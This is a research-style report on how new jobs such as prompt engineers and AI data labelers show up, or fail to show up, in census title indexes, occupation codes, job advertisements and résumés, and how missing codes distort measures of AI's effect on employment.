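Younger, better-educated and urban workers are more likely to do new work. Among people in the same occupation, industry and county, those with a degree beyond a bachelor's are 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than high school graduates, according to Autor and colleagues. Self-employed people are about 3 points less likely to hold one than employees. The difference may be real, or it may partly reflect how freelancers describe themselves, since an answer such as "consultant" gives the program little to match. Either way, it is a reason to expect the index to be slow to include data labelers, many of whom freelance.

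The occupations where new work appears have also changed. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, near the middle of the pay scale, while in 2011 to 2023 more than four in ten were professionals or managers. Data labeling doesn't fit the recent pattern well if coders classify it as clerical work.

People in new work earn about 17 percent more than other workers on average, mostly because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Within the same occupation, the difference is 2.7 percent, or 1.8 percent after the researchers also adjust for education, age, industry, county and other characteristics. Lin had estimated a premium of 30 percent or more for 1990 and 2000. He could see only occupation codes, so he compared people in occupations with many new titles, such as computing, with people in other occupations. His figure therefore probably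 includes much of the usual pay gap between those occupations.

The pay premium is largest for the newest titles, particularly those linked to technology. GPT-4o, a language model, identified the technology-linked titles, and human checkers agreed with 95 percent of its decisions in a sample. The table gives the approximate difference in pay from jobs that already existed in 1970, with all controls included.

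| Title entered the index | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other new titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | About 0 | −1.3% |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | 4.8% | 9.6% | 3.1% |

The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary of the research, attributes the higher pay to expertise that is new and scarce. On this view, the premium shrinks as more people learn the skill. The table fits that account but doesn't prove it, because the older titles may never have paid more, even when they were new. The researchers also can't rule out that the people who move into new work would have earned more anyway. Census records that link the same people in 1940 and 1950 offer some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Workers who had held new titles in 1940 earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar workers, whether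 or not they were still in new work.

If scarcity explains the premium, the premium should vary widely among data labelers. Many people could quickly learn to rate chatbot answers for tone, so a generalist's premium would probably be small and brief. A doctor who corrects a model's medical answers has knowledge that takes years to acquire.

### The title before the code

A new job can appear in the index well before it has its own code in the classification. "Web designer" was a new title in 2000, and the Bureau put it with network analysts. By 2018 the Bureau's list had a separate code for web and digital interface designers, which now covers the title. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970. OMB issued the first SOC in 1977, and the SOC now has a code for the occupation. "Artificial intelligence specialist" has been in the index since 2000, but the 2018 SOC has no separate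 code for it.

Sometimes an occupation gets a code before related titles enter the index. "Solar photovoltaic electrician" was added in the 2018 edition, eight years after solar installers gained an SOC code, and the Bureau added data science titles for its 2020 data, two years after the code for data scientists took effect. Comparing editions of the index is a good way to look for new jobs that have no code, but a missing title is weak evidence that a job doesn't exist.

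Autor and colleagues suggest applying language-processing tools directly to the written answers, which could reveal new work before the next edition of the index. The American Community Survey covers roughly 1 percent of the population each year, so if 10,000 people worked as prompt engineers, about 100 of them might be in the sample. That would be enough to notice the title but too few for reliable figures on pay by state or industry.

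Such a search would also find titles in answers that the Bureau's program codes without a clerk. If the program codes "AI trainer" as an ordinary training job, clerks may not see the title often enough to propose adding it to the index.

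## Can job advertisements and résumés show a new occupation earlier?

Job advertisements and résumés may mention new work years before the Census Bureau adds a title to its index, because employers advertise when they want to hire and people update their résumés when they want to change jobs. In 2026 two researchers searched such text for AI occupations. Rawat, an independent researcher, concluded from job advertisements that prompt engineers and AI safety researchers were becoming new occupations. Nordfors, who works for BOLD, a company with résumé-building tools, concluded that AI had given people a new vocabulary but had not yet created an occupation.

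### Advertisements that fit no group

Rawat collected 84,988 English-language advertisements from six job sites, covering each quarter from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. A language model converted each job description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers. A program then grouped advertisements with similar numbers, ignoring job titles and requiring at least 30 advertisements to form a group. It found 34 groups in the first quarter and 43 in the last.

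Each quarter, 13 to 16 percent of the advertisements fit none of the groups. Researchers usually discard these as noise. Rawat argues that some of them are the earliest advertisements for a new job, posted by too few employers to form a group of 30. To find these, Rawat ran the program again on the leftovers alone, with a minimum group size of five, and got 412 small groups. Of these, 87 (21 percent) overlapped by at least 60 percent with a stable, full-sized group in a later quarter.

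Rawat designed an emergence score to pick out such clusters in advance. The score is the average of six parts, each between 0 and 1. Rawat also trained a statistical model to predict which clusters would become stable. The last column shows how heavily that model weighted each part.

| Part of the score | What it measures | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | How similar the cluster's advertisements are to each other | 0.31 |
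| Novelty | Share of advertisements that mention skills rare in O*NET | 0.44 |
| Distinctiveness | How much the cluster differs from the closest full-sized group | 0.18 |
| Taxonomy gap | How poorly its skills match any O*NET occupation | 0.29 |
| Growth | Average quarterly growth in the number of advertisements | 0.61 |
| Agreement across sites | How far the skills overlap from one job site to another | 0.58 |

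Prompt engineers had the highest score, 0.824. They scored 0.79 for cohesion, 0.84 for growth, 0.77 for agreement across sites and a maximum 1 for the taxonomy gap, which leaves an average of about 0.77 for novelty and distinctiveness.

Rawat measures growth by dividing the increase in advertisements since the previous quarter by the previous quarter's number plus one. A cluster that goes from five advertisements to ten gets 5/6, or 0.83, for that quarter. Five extra advertisements can therefore make a tiny cluster look like a fast-growing occupation, and growth has the largest weight in the model.

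### Testing the emergence score

Human annotators judged 120 of the clusters. They accepted 77 percent of those scoring above 0.75 as coherent new occupations, compared with a base rate of 21 percent. Of all accepted clusters, 68 percent scored above 0.75. Raising the cutoff to 0.80 increased the acceptance rate to 82 percent, but only 51 percent of all accepted clusters scored above it. These are decent results for a screening tool, but the annotators were judging advertisements and had no evidence about how many people did the jobs.

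The four highest scores in the third quarter of 2024 were for prompt engineers, AI safety and alignment researchers, foundation model engineers (who build the large models behind chatbots) and agent systems engineers. This ranking may be unreliable because Rawat added job sites that quarter, and the number of advertisements rose 41 percent. The growth measure uses the number of advertisements, not their share of the total, so a job could appear to grow only because Rawat was looking in more places.

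The taxonomy gap score also favors technology jobs, because any of them can get full marks through O*NET's catch-all computer category. A cluster with full marks on this part needs to average 0.70 on the other five to pass the 0.75 threshold, while a cluster with no taxonomy gap needs to average 0.90.

Rawat reports that all four jobs formed stable groups by early 2025, but the collection of advertisements ends in the third quarter of 2024, and Rawat describes no later ones. The main test of the prediction model has the same problem. Rawat trained the model on data up to early 2024 and tested it on the next two quarters, predicting which clusters would be stable two quarters later. Those outcomes fall in late 2024 and early 2025, after the described data end.

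On that test the model got an F1 score of 0.74. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real cases the model found. Picking the clusters with the most advertisements scored 0.39. The simple average of the six parts scored nearly as high as the model, at 0.71, and Rawat recommends it because it is easier to interpret.

Rawat also looked back at three jobs that are now established, to find out whether the score would have flagged them early.

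| Job | Score first above 0.75 | Stable group |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2023 |
| DevOps or site reliability engineer | Second quarter of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| MLOps engineer | Third quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2024 |

Data engineers build systems that store and move data, DevOps engineers automate the release of software, and MLOps engineers do similar work for machine learning. Employers were hiring for all three well before late 2022, so if the program couldn't form a group of data engineers that year, the likely reason is the sample or the program. The check therefore shows that a high score can precede a stable group, but not that a high score identifies new work. The first flags for all three jobs also fall within the quarters used to train the model, although Rawat calls the check "held-out" evidence, meaning that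 it used data that played no part in developing the score.

About 19 percent of the high-scoring clusters never became stable during the eight quarters. Five clusters each came from one employer's in-house titles. "AI Solutions Architect", for example, scored 0.78 in 2023, but almost all of its advertisements came from one large cloud computing company. These clusters should have scored low on agreement across sites, but they scored well, perhaps because the employers posted the same text on several sites. In two other clusters, employers had described ordinary machine learning jobs with new words.

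Three more were gig jobs that grew quickly and collapsed within a quarter or two. One of them, "AI Content Moderator", scored 0.71 for cohesion but only 0.12 for growth and 0.21 for agreement across sites. Screening out fads this way is sensible, but it would probably also lower data labeling's score, because a few contractors and platforms recruit many of the labelers. An "AI Tutor" cluster mixed school tutoring with work on language models, much as "AI trainer" confuses the Census Bureau's coders. So this score may be poorly suited to finding the kind of AI work with the best case for an SOC code.

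### Testing whether AI workers form a group

Nordfors defines an occupation as a group whose members share a vocabulary and also resemble each other in other ways, such as their wider skills and backgrounds. He started with 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026 and kept those with at least one of 34 AI or information technology keywords. He then drew 15,000 of these for each half-year and tracked 364 terms. He also ran the analysis month by month to date the changes.

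The test has four steps:

1. For each pair of terms, measure how often they occur on the same résumés. Then shuffle each term at random among the résumés 200 times and measure again. Two terms count as linked only if they really occur together more often than in the shuffled versions.
2. Take a group of terms, such as those for AI, and compare the share of linked pairs in it with the share among all the terms. A ratio of 1 means that the group is no more connected than the rest, and a ratio well above 1 means that it is a real vocabulary.
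3. Do the same for people, using pairs of résumés in place of pairs of terms.
4. Delete the group's terms from every résumé and repeat the test on people, to find out whether they have anything else in common.

Nordfors used 22 AI terms, which make 231 pairs. In late 2022, the terms were no more connected to one another than other technical terms were (a ratio of 0.96). The number of linked pairs then jumped from 39 in December 2023 to 89 in January 2024. By the second half of 2025, 199 pairs (86 percent) were linked, compared with 41 percent among all terms. The AI terms also remained connected when he removed the word "ai".

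He checked the method on web development, which has its own O*NET occupation, and on data engineering, a common job title that O*NET divides among database architects, statisticians and data scientists.

| Field | Ratio for terms | Ratio for people (95% interval) | Nordfors's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 2.21 | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.21) | An occupation |
| Generative AI | 2.09 | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) | A vocabulary without a distinct group |
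| Data engineering | No vocabulary of its own | Not tested | A catch-all title |

Web developers resembled each other only 12 percent more than other technical workers did, and people in the AI group resembled each other no more than other technical workers did. Nordfors had chosen terms such as "sql" and "etl" to represent data engineering, but they always ended up in a broader vocabulary for business analytics.

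For the removal test, Nordfors compared every résumé that had at least one AI term with résumés of similar length that had none. The ratio for the 5,702 AI résumés from the second half of 2025 was 3.12, but it fell to 0.98 when he deleted the 22 AI terms. Seven general words, including "ai", "chatgpt" and "prompts", explained all of the similarity that made the group look like a tight community. Deleting the 15 technical terms, such as the names of programming tools, did not reduce the similarity.

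The people who mentioned AI on their résumés had formed a real group earlier. In late 2022 the ratio was still 2.08 without the AI terms, because most of them were machine learning and data science specialists. It fell to 1.04 in the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT led business analysts, project managers and marketers to add AI to their résumés. A smaller group that used the technical terms lasted longer. It had 280 people in the sample and a ratio of 2.31 in early 2023, but by late 2025 it had grown to 1,686 people and its ratio had fallen to 0.97.

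This is good evidence that a mention of AI on a résumé tells us little else about a person's career, but weaker evidence that AI has produced no occupation. Five of the seven groups that Nordfors tested, including DevOps, had inconclusive results for people. The ratio for DevOps was 1.06, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.18. If the test can't confirm DevOps engineers as a group, it may also miss a real group of AI workers.

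Nordfors also interprets the removal test in opposite ways. In his theory, falling apart without its vocabulary marks a group as an occupation, because the words hold the people together. In his instructions for using the method and his verdict on AI, the group has to hold together without its vocabulary. On the theoretical reading, the drop from 3.12 to 0.98 would count in favor of an AI occupation. His verdict still seems more plausible, since the words that mattered were popular labels and not the tools of a trade. But his results for web developers include no removal test, so it is unclear whether they would have passed.

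His discussion is also more tentative than his headline conclusion. He describes AI as a "potential emerging occupation" and suggests that creating an official "AI Engineer" category could help an occupation form by giving people a shared identity. But employers already use that title loosely. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) cites a study of Dutch advertisements from 2018 to 2021 that found three different jobs under it. An official category might bring these together, or it might become another catch-all like "data engineer".

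### Why the two conclusions differ

Rawat and Nordfors disagree about data engineers as well as AI. Rawat cites them as an occupation that the score detected early, while Nordfors cites them as a job title that doesn't correspond to an occupation. Both can be right by their own criteria, because employers may describe a job consistently even though the people who hold it come from several fields and share skills with all of them.

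Advertisements pick up new work faster than résumés because they describe what an employer wants from the next person hired, while a résumé covers a whole career. A technical writer who became a prompt engineer in 2023 would still have a résumé that looked mostly like a technical writer's, so a new occupation may take years to show up in Nordfors's data even if it is real. But advertisements also pick up fashions in wording and jobs that employers never fill.

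The size of the group a study looks for also affects what it can find. Rawat looked for clusters as small as five advertisements, while Nordfors tested generative AI as one field, with "prompt engineering" as just one of its 22 terms. If a few thousand prompt engineers formed a separate occupation while most people who mention AI stayed in their old ones, Nordfors's average would hardly change. His result is evidence against a single occupation for AI workers, but it doesn't rule out a narrow one.

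On this point Rawat's standard is closer to the government's, because the SOC's rules don't require people in an occupation to share a background or a wider set of skills. A former teacher and a former journalist who both rate chatbot answers belong in the same occupation, though Nordfors's test might find nothing else they share. But the SOC Policy Committee also needs evidence that a survey could find the workers, and a cluster of 118 advertisements for prompt engineers provides little.

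Other advertisements mostly support Nordfors on AI as a whole. In December 2025, 4.2 percent of American advertisements on the job site Indeed mentioned AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The share was nearly 45 percent in data and analytics, about 15 percent in marketing and 9 percent in human resources. So employers were adding AI to existing jobs in many fields.

The same pattern casts doubt on Rawat's agent systems engineers. Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* counts nearly 90,000 advertisements that involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It found that employers were mostly hiring for this work under titles that had existed for years, with new titles such as "prompt engineer" or "AI orchestrator" as exceptions.

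Neither method would have given the SOC committee much warning this time. Nordfors's AI vocabulary appeared five months before OMB asked for proposals in June 2024, and Rawat's ranking covers the quarter in which the comment period closed. Both researchers published in 2026. The methods are even less useful for detecting data labelers. Nordfors's sample would include a résumé that listed "AI trainer", because of the word "AI", but not one that mentioned only "data annotation".

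### Prompt engineer as a job title, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, before there were many advertisements for prompt engineers, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that people would no longer be doing prompt engineering in five years, according to Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*. The job title became famous anyway. In February 2023 the Washington Post described the "AI whisperer" as technology's hottest new job, in an article that quoted the programmer Willison (2023), who linked to it on his blog.

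Early advertisements for prompt engineers were few. TIME for Kids' *This AI Job Is Hot* reports that Anthropic offered up to $335,000 for a "prompt engineer and librarian" in San Francisco, and that Boston Children's Hospital also advertised a prompt engineering job. In May 2023 the World Economic Forum named prompt engineering the top new job of the year. By August the business newsletter CFO Brew was already describing the skill as old news in *So long, prompt engineers* (2023).

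Indeed searches for prompt engineer roles rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then fell to between 20 and 30, according to People Matters, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In May 2024 a Lightcast economist said that demand for the title had increased fivefold over the past year, according to SHRM's *Another Task for HR in the Gen AI Era*. Two months later the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" at £65,000 to £135,000, to draw out what advanced AI systems could do. So employer demand was still rising a year after searches peaked, and anyone who judged the occupation by searches would have concluded too early that it was disappearing.

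On April 7, 2025, Vu and Oppenlaender searched LinkedIn in 60 countries for advertisements with the title "prompt engineer" or one of four established data and AI titles. After they removed duplicates, 72 of the 20,662 advertisements, or 0.35 percent, were for prompt engineers. There were 8,272 for data engineers, about 115 times as many.

The 72 advertisements asked for an unusual mix of skills. A category consisting mainly of prompt design skills made up 18.7 percent of the technical requirements, compared with 3.6 percent for the other jobs. But Python, a programming language, appeared 33 times, so perhaps half of the employers wanted someone who could code. Under the SOC's rules, many of those workers would count as software developers. Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is a skill useful in many professions rather than a profession of its own. They expect demand for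 the title peaked around the time of their count, because AI agents increasingly write their own prompts.

Other evidence from 2025 also suggests weak demand for prompt engineers. Microsoft had asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering, and prompt engineer ranked second from the bottom, according to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*. Salesforce Ben reported that a vice president at Indeed described advertisements for the role as minimal.

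Prompt engineering kept spreading as a skill, however. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* gives yearly figures for American advertisements that asked for it. IT Jobs Watch's *Prompt Engineering Jobs* (2025) and *Hybrid/Remote Prompt Engineering Contract Job Trends* (2026) do the same for two parts of the British market.

| Period | Advertisements | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
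| 2023 | 1,400 | Skill, United States | Lightcast |
| 2024 | Nearly 6,300 | Skill, United States | Lightcast |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 118 | Rawat's cluster, six job sites | Rawat |
| April 7, 2025 | 72 | Title, LinkedIn, 60 countries | Vu and Oppenlaender |
| Six months to May 23, 2025 | 20 (3 a year earlier) | Skill, permanent jobs, United Kingdom | IT Jobs Watch |
| Six months to January 11, 2026 | 64 (8 a year earlier) | Skill, remote or hybrid contracts, United Kingdom | IT Jobs Watch |

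The figures come from different sources and measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. Nobody seems to have published a count of the title itself for the whole period. Still, thousands of employers asked for the skill in 2024, while the title was rare in spring 2025.

The title "prompt engineer" was still in use in August 2026. The French recruiter Silkhom included it among 26 AI jobs in a pay survey, which it says draws on real placements in permanent posts. The average salary for the job was about €49,700, the lowest of the 12 listed in Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026). The magazine said prompting was really a skill that developers and other staff should have. Most advertised salaries were never close to Anthropic's $335,000. The job site ZipRecruiter put the average American salary for the job at $62,977 in May 2024, with some as low as $32,500.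 Some of the low figures may be for people who rate chatbot answers, since contractors have also given them the title.

Employers have adopted another new title, "forward-deployed engineer" or architect, for someone who sets up AI systems for customers. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* reports that listings mentioning either version rose from about 300 in 2022 and 2023 to more than 5,000 by early 2026. This count is probably somewhat too high because it includes mentions in the job description as well as in the title. Even so, there is stronger evidence of a growing job for forward-deployed engineers than for prompt engineers, although the SOC committee would have to decide whether their duties differ enough from those of other software engineers.

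### The limits of advertisements and résumés

Counts of job advertisements don't measure the number of workers, or even vacancies. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, warn that one online posting may stand for no vacancy or for several. Companies have reasons to advertise jobs that don't exist, often called "ghost" jobs, in a fashionable field, such as collecting résumés or appearing to grow. The count for a new job title with only a few dozen advertisements would be especially easy to distort.

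Duplicates cause a similar problem. In 2019, researchers at the University of Virginia reported a comparison of data from Burning Glass, the company that became Lightcast, and the National Labor Exchange, a nonprofit source of American advertisements. Burning Glass had 24 percent more records for the same region and period, but 29 percent of them were duplicates, compared with 6 percent at the Exchange. Burning Glass therefore had only 88 distinct advertisements for every 94 at the Exchange. Vu and Oppenlaender removed almost 40 percent of their 34,010 LinkedIn records as duplicates.

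Online advertisements also overrepresent large firms and highly educated workers, according to Meisenbacher and colleagues. This makes engineers easier to find than clerical workers, and probably helps explain why private researchers know more about prompt engineers than about data labelers. Many labelers sign up directly on a platform's website, so there may never be an advertisement to count.

Private companies hold most of the data and rarely publish their methods, so outsiders can't easily check how they remove duplicates or assign occupations. Independent researchers have found that Burning Glass's entries for occupation, education and experience were less than 80 percent accurate. Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market* already includes an occupation called "Generative Artificial Intelligence Engineer", which shows how quickly a private company can add one. But a private company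 doesn't have to publish a definition that other people can apply, or make sure that a survey can find the workers.

The definition of an AI job also changes. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Lightcast counts an advertisement as an AI job if it asks for at least one skill on a list that the company updates every year. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* explains that the 2026 update added 24 skills and a new category for AI agents, bringing the list to more than 300 skills. With a longer list, more advertisements count as AI jobs even if employers write the same ones. The updates are necessary because a list from 2022 would miss most of today's AI work, but they make it hard to tell how much of a rise in AI jobs is real.

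Meisenbacher and colleagues took a more open approach. They extracted tasks, skills, pay and occupation codes from 155 million National Labor Exchange advertisements and published the tools they used, so anyone can inspect how the tools work. However, the tools assign each advertisement to an existing O*NET occupation, so they would classify an advertisement for a prompt engineer under an older occupation. A researcher would have to look at the tasks within each occupation to notice a new kind of work.

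Résumés avoid ghost jobs but have other limitations. Nordfors's résumés all come from one company's users, and only researchers the company approves can use them to check his results. People also choose what to include. Someone who rates chatbot answers in the evenings might leave that off a résumé meant for accounting firms, and nondisclosure agreements may keep other data labelers from describing their work.

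## How do missing codes distort measures of AI's effect on jobs?

Economists who study AI's effect on employment use occupation codes to decide which workers AI is likely to affect, and then to count how many of those workers still have jobs. A missing code can cause an error at either step. New work may have no task list for researchers to rate, and the people who do it may be counted under the wrong occupation or not at all.

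### Building an exposure score

An AI exposure score measures how well AI could do the tasks listed for an occupation, or how much people already use AI for them. The task lists usually come from O*NET. Researchers judge whether AI can help with each task, then combine those judgments into one score for the occupation.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, uses task ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task gets one point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if that would require extra software built on the model, and no points otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks. A hypothetical occupation with 20 listed tasks, of which six get one point and four get half a point, would score (6 + 4 × 0.5) / 20, or 0.40.

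These ratings measure what AI could do. Anthropic combines them with the Anthropic Economic Index, its record of what people use Claude for. The index also depends on O*NET, because a program assigns each conversation to one of the database's tasks. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) used the Claude data to measure each task's exposure as its share of all queries, then added up the shares by occupation. They found slightly higher exposure in better-paid jobs.

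In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics released an official measure of occupations' exposure to AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. The Bureau used five outside sources, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Three compare AI's capabilities with an occupation's tasks or abilities, and two use records of what people did with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The very high group has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the roughly 800 for which the Bureau makes projections.

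The categories are relative, so an occupation with low exposure may still have tasks that AI can do. They also don't distinguish AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one, and the Bureau warns against reading them as forecasts. It expects employment to fall by 5 percent for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers, though both occupations are in the top group.

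Economists look for AI's effects on jobs by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure scores, but their results conflict. According to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, one tracker showed a rise in unemployment claims among some highly exposed groups, such as those with more education, while the Yale Budget Lab found no evidence that language models had affected employment or wages. The tracker's creators caution that other changes in the economy could explain the rise.

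### Work that is missing from the lists

If a task isn't on an occupation's list, nobody rates it and no program can assign a conversation to it. Suppose workers in the invented occupation take on four new tasks, such as checking a chatbot's replies before customers receive them. The official score stays at 0.40. If AI can't speed up any of the new tasks, the correct score would be 8/24, or 0.33. If a model alone could speed up all four, it would be 12/24, or 0.50. A missing task can make a job look either more or less exposed than it is.

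Lists also fall behind in jobs that have little to do with AI. Brookings gives the example of electricians at Base Power, a Texas company that installs home batteries. They need to understand systems that send power from the house to the grid as well as into the house, but O*NET describes what a typical electrician does.

Usage data also miss or misclassify some AI supervision. When a marketing manager reads an AI system's draft and corrects it by hand, she sends no message, so the chatbot company has no record of the work. If she asks Claude to look for errors in the draft, the program has to assign the conversation to an existing task, perhaps one that belongs to proofreaders. Proofreaders would then look slightly more exposed to AI because of her work.

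Workers in residual categories pose a different problem, because O*NET has no task or skill data for the "All Other" titles themselves. Researchers can leave these workers out or borrow data from similar occupations. Esposito and Zhang, who tested whether job losses were larger in exposed industries, had no scores for occupations covering 7.3 percent of employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a method that matches every occupation in its projections to some O*NET data, but it says there isn't necessarily one right way to do this. For Computer Occupations, All Other, the obvious source is the named occupations within it, so a prompt engineer counted there would get a score that depends on the work of penetration testers and blockchain engineers.

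If coders classified a data labeler as a data entry keyer, the labeler would get the keyers' score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of keyers to fall by 26 percent by 2035, because of AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text. Labelers could also affect this forecast. According to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it projects employment partly by extending past trends, and it generally adjusts for new technology only when there is convincing evidence. If employers hired more labelers and coders counted them as keyers, the past decline in keyers would look smaller, and the projected decline might too.

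### Workers who take on other occupations' tasks

Exposure scores also assume that people do the tasks of their own occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026) tested this in *Work at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI, using a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users. The users had given their department or role when they signed up for a business account, and the researchers placed them in eight groups, including design, finance and sales.

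A model assigned each message to one O*NET work activity. The researchers then compared the activity with the user's occupation:

- 61.5 percent of messages were generic, meaning that the activity resembled work done in most of the groups.
- 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation. The activity was on O*NET's list for that occupation or was very similar to one that was.
- 16.8 percent concerned tasks that belonged to a different occupation.

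Of the messages that weren't generic, 43.5 percent were about another occupation's tasks. The share was 77 percent for customer experience staff, 75 percent for designers and 69 percent for human resources staff. Common examples included calculating financial data, fixing computer problems and writing promotional material.

Some occupations mostly borrow tasks, and others mostly lend them.

| Occupation | Share of its own messages about other occupations' tasks | Average share of other groups' messages about its tasks |
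|---|---|---|
| Design | 35.2% | 1.7% |
| Marketing | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| Engineering | 18.5% | 7.4% |

When a usage index credits a conversation to the occupation that normally does the task, a designer who asks a chatbot to fix a website raises the measured exposure of web developers, not designers. Such an index would probably overstate the exposure of marketers and engineers and understate that of designers. *Working with AI* (2025), the study behind the Copilot data, makes a similar criticism of the first Claude index. The Copilot researchers classified conversations by work activities, which several occupations can share, instead of by tasks that belong to one occupation.

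The OpenAI figures don't show how much AI has changed people's jobs, because the researchers could not observe how the same people would have divided their work without AI. If designers were already fixing websites in 2021 and O*NET didn't list the task, the study would still count that work as crossing into another occupation. The sample covers only people with a stated role on a ChatGPT Business account, and a message may lead to an hour's work or to none. OpenAI also benefits commercially from evidence that ChatGPT widens what workers can do.

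The study probably misses most AI supervision as well. Chin and Richmond manually classed editing written material as generic, so a request for help correcting an AI draft would usually fall into the generic group, whether it came from a lawyer or a salesperson. They warn that measures built only on existing job descriptions will gradually diverge from how people actually divide their work.

### A worked example

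In a hypothetical example, an occupation code covers 500,000 workers, and employers use AI to eliminate 60,000 of those jobs over two years. Meanwhile, 50,000 people start new jobs evaluating the AI systems' output. The economy has lost a net 10,000 jobs, but the published figures depend on which occupation code the evaluators are counted under.

| Where the evaluators go | Recorded size of the original code | Recorded change | Change in the residual category | Change in total employment |
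|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original code | 490,000 | −2% | None | −10,000 |
| A residual category | 440,000 | −12% | +50,000 | −10,000 |
| Nowhere, because they are contractors whom the survey leaves out | 440,000 | −12% | None | −60,000 |

If coders put the evaluators in the original code, total employment is right, but the occupation's employment falls by only 2 percent, which makes AI look almost harmless even though 60,000 of the original jobs disappeared. Employment would fall by the same amount if 50,000 of the original workers had kept their jobs and switched to evaluating AI output, and only 10,000 had been laid off. An economist couldn't use the employment count to distinguish these outcomes, although the first is much worse for workers.

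If the evaluators are counted in a residual category, total employment is still right, and the 12 percent fall accurately measures how much of the old work has gone. But the fall is misleading as a measure of AI's overall effect on jobs, because the offsetting rise is in a category that could have grown for many other reasons.

The residual category can distort a comparison in two ways, because the misplaced jobs are missing from the exposed group and inflate the group meant to show what happens without AI. Suppose an economist compares the original code with a group of less exposed occupations that has 5 million workers and includes the residual category. Without the evaluators, this group would have grown by 50,000 workers, or 1 percent. With them, it grows by 2 percent, and the gap in growth between the two groups is 14 percentage points. The gap would have been 3 points if the evaluators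 had stayed in the original code.

Total employment is wrong only if the survey misses the evaluators altogether, as the yearly employer survey would if they were independent contractors.

All of these outcomes occur in real AI work. Examples include programmers who keep their old occupational code while reviewing AI-written software, prompt engineers in a residual category, and freelance data labelers whom the employer survey leaves out. The direction of the error therefore depends on the kind of work, and economists can't correct for it by assuming that official figures always exaggerate job losses.

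### Job losses that appear before gains

Esposito and Zhang argued in November 2026 that payroll statistics record job losses from AI promptly but job gains late. Both work at Micro1, which recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers, so the company has an interest in people seeing such work as new employment that official figures miss.

Their argument builds on a common distinction in economics. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a report Gallup wrote for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains it with examples. Technology has a displacement effect when it takes over people's tasks, as online booking did with some of the work of travel agents. It has a reinstatement effect when it creates new tasks for people, such as developing software. It can also make the remaining work more productive, which raises demand for it. The net effect on jobs depends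 on all three.

Esposito and Zhang add that AI may cut jobs at existing companies before it creates them at new ones. A software company that already has customers and a support desk can use AI to answer support questions fairly soon, and may then need fewer staff. A founder who uses AI to build a new product still has to find customers and make the product reliable before hiring anyone. In the meantime, the founder or contractors do the work, and neither appears on a payroll.

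The computing era gives this some support. Firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998, according to the same paper. Esposito and Zhang also compared industries by their exposure to automation patents. By 1982, firms that predated 1977 had lost more jobs in the more exposed industries. Each additional standard deviation of exposure (a standard measure of how far industries typically differ) was associated with further losses of about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment. They estimated that newer firms in those industries had added about 6 percent by 1998, but the standard error of that estimate is 7.2, so the evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains that should have followed.

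### The net reinstatement ratio

To track both sides, Esposito and Zhang propose a net reinstatement ratio:

Rₜ = Σⱼ Hⱼₜ (additional activities) / Σⱼ Hⱼₜ (displaced tasks)

H is paid hours, j stands for each activity or task, and t is the date. Both sums run from the same base year. A ratio above 1 means that new activities use more paid hours than automation has removed. In the invented example, if everyone works the same hours, the true ratio is 50,000/60,000, or 0.83. If the evaluators are contractors and the data cover only payroll, the recorded ratio is zero. If the evaluators are counted under the original code, an economist sees only a net loss of 10,000 jobs and can't calculate the ratio.

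The lower half is hard to measure even with perfect codes. It requires an estimate of how many hours people would have worked on the displaced tasks if nobody had automated them. Esposito and Zhang tried a rough historical version for 1990 to 2018. Using the job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index, they assigned 32.4 million full-time-equivalent workers to new work. They then divided this by two measures of loss:

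- Occupations that shrank lost 11.1 million full-time equivalents, which gives a ratio of 2.92.
- Measured against the growth of total employment, occupations that fell behind lost 29.6 million, which gives a ratio of 1.09.

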